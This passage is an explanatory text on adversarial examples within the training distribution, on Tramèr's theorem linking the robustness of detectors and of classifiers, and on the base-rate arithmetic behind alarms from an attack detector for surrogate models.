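An attacker can also search among inputs that the training generator could have produced. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, trained classifiers on about 500,000 computer-generated images of objects, with camera and lighting settings drawn uniformly from fixed ranges. They then took images that the classifier labelled correctly and searched nearby settings for ones that it got wrong. Moving the camera produced an error in 71 per cent of cases, with an average change in position of 1.83 per cent. Changing the lighting produced one in 42 per cent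 of cases, with an average change of 6.52 per cent.

These classifiers were not very accurate (a standard one labelled only 75 per cent of ordinary test images correctly), so it is unsurprising that many images had an error close by. But on simpler artificial data, where the classifiers were over 99 per cent accurate, the same search still found errors near almost every point until the training set reached a critical size. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised that size almost a hundredfold, and with 500 dimensions even 10 million training points were not enough. In 100 dimensions, retraining with 20,000 of the errors added to 100,000 ordinary points made no difference.

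The errors in the artificial data lay close to the true boundary between the classes. Madan and colleagues argue that in high-dimensional spaces most points are near such a boundary, so a small error in the learned boundary's position leaves almost every input close to a misclassified point.

Kindermans and Staats found far fewer failures when they restricted attacks to drawings their generator could produce. They trained on 66 million drawings and report that such robustness becomes harder to achieve as the dimension grows. The two studies are consistent, since both suggest that failures inside the distribution become rarer when the training data are dense enough for the dimension.

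Distance to the nearest training sample is a poor detector of these inputs. If the model's failures are spread evenly through the distribution, a distance threshold will flag them no more often than ordinary inputs. It can do better only if the model fails mainly in the gaps between training samples.

Developers can look for such inputs before an attacker does. Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, drew inputs from a known distribution while favouring those that gave a chosen classifier output. With z for the generator's settings, the method samples from

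p(z | target output) ∝ p(z) · p(target output | z).

The first factor gives more weight to settings that are common in the training distribution, and the second to settings that give the desired output. The method does not need the classifier's gradients. In one test, a generator with three numerical settings drew a triangle on a rectangle to make either a house or a rocket. When Booth and colleagues asked for images to which the classifier assigned equal probabilities of being a house or a rocket, most of the results looked ambiguous to people as well, so the classifier's uncertainty was reasonable.

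For a surrogate, developers could instead favour settings where the model's error, checked against the solver, is large. This requires a solver run for each candidate, but they would then know whether the model has serious failures that a distance alarm could not detect.

### Why detection is almost as hard as classification

Many published detectors have failed against attackers who knew how they worked. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a theoretical reason to expect this.

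In his setting, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at a parent input x, up to size ε, if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered input within ε of x. Anyone who has such a detector can construct a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the received input q. If the detector accepts q, use its label.
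2. If it rejects q, search for an input x′ within ε/2 of q that it accepts, and use the label of x′.

Suppose q is within ε/2 of its parent. The search in step 2 will find an input, because the detector accepts the parent itself. Any x′ it finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the parent, by the triangle inequality. The detector accepted x′, so its label for x′ must be correct. A robust detector for changes of size 0.10 therefore contains all the information needed for a robust classifier for changes of size 0.05. Tramèr also proves that a robust classifier at ε/2 gives a robust detector at ε.

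The measure used for the size of a change must obey the triangle inequality. Euclidean length does, and so does the number of altered readings in the heat exchanger attacks, but the usual measure for patches stuck onto an image does not. Rejecting an ordinary input must count as an error, which rules out a detector that rejects everything. The detector must also withstand every change within ε, not just a particular set of attacks.

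The construction is usually impractical because the search in step 2 can take far too long, but Tramèr argues that it is still informative. It needs no extra data, and the evidence so far suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing time does.

He used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. Twelve of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. For example, one detector's claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at least 75 per cent for attacks up to an L2 length of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy at 1.45, where the best known result was 30 per cent. The results for the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues implied at least 81 per cent, where the best known result was 59 per cent. Most of the studies had tested only fixed attacks, which suggests that they overestimated their detectors,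 although the theorem does not prove this in any single case.

The theorem covers inference networks that classify measurements, provided that no allowed change to a measurement alters its correct class. The same argument would work for a surrogate if "correct" meant within a set tolerance of the solver's answer for the parent input. That standard suits a falsified sensor reading but not a real change in the physical input, which also changes the correct answer.

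A nearest-sample alarm is a simple detector, so it is unlikely to make a fragile model robust to every attack within a useful budget. It can still catch attackers who do not know about it or who make larger changes than necessary.

### How many alarms are attacks

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, and the detector catches 90 per cent of them with 5 per cent false alarms. It flags 9 attacks and about 500 of the 9,990 other inputs. The share of alarms that are attacks is

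9 / (9 + 499.5) ≈ 1.8 per cent.

For half of the alarms to be attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent with no drop in the detection rate. An investigator who ranks distances against those of held-out inputs would need more than 1,100 such inputs to obtain a p-value that small. If the triangle inequality limits the detection rate to 9.5 per cent, as in the first example, fewer than 1 in 500 alarms would be attacks.

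Published scores can hide this problem. The AUROC is the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random ordinary one, so it does not depend on how common attacks are. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size. They also report a score based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct. But precision depends on the mix of inputs, and the detector described above would have a precision of about 95 per cent in a test with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary inputs.

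Legitimate but unfamiliar inputs also cause false alarms, and these are harder to prevent. If 100 of the 10,000 inputs came from a new operating range and the detector flagged 70 of them along with 9 attacks, attacks would make up 11 per cent of the 79 alarms, even if no familiar input caused a false alarm. Raising the threshold would help only if the attacks lay farther from the training data than the inputs from the new range did.

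A second check can increase the share of alarms that are attacks if it uses different evidence, such as a reading from an independent sensor. Suppose it also flags 90 per cent of attacks and 5 per cent of other inputs, and its errors are unrelated to those of the distance check. In the original example, both checks would then flag about 8 attacks and 25 other inputs, so about a quarter of the joint alarms would be attacks. Combining two distances computed from the same input would usually help much less, because an unusual but valid input tends to be far from the training samples by both measures.
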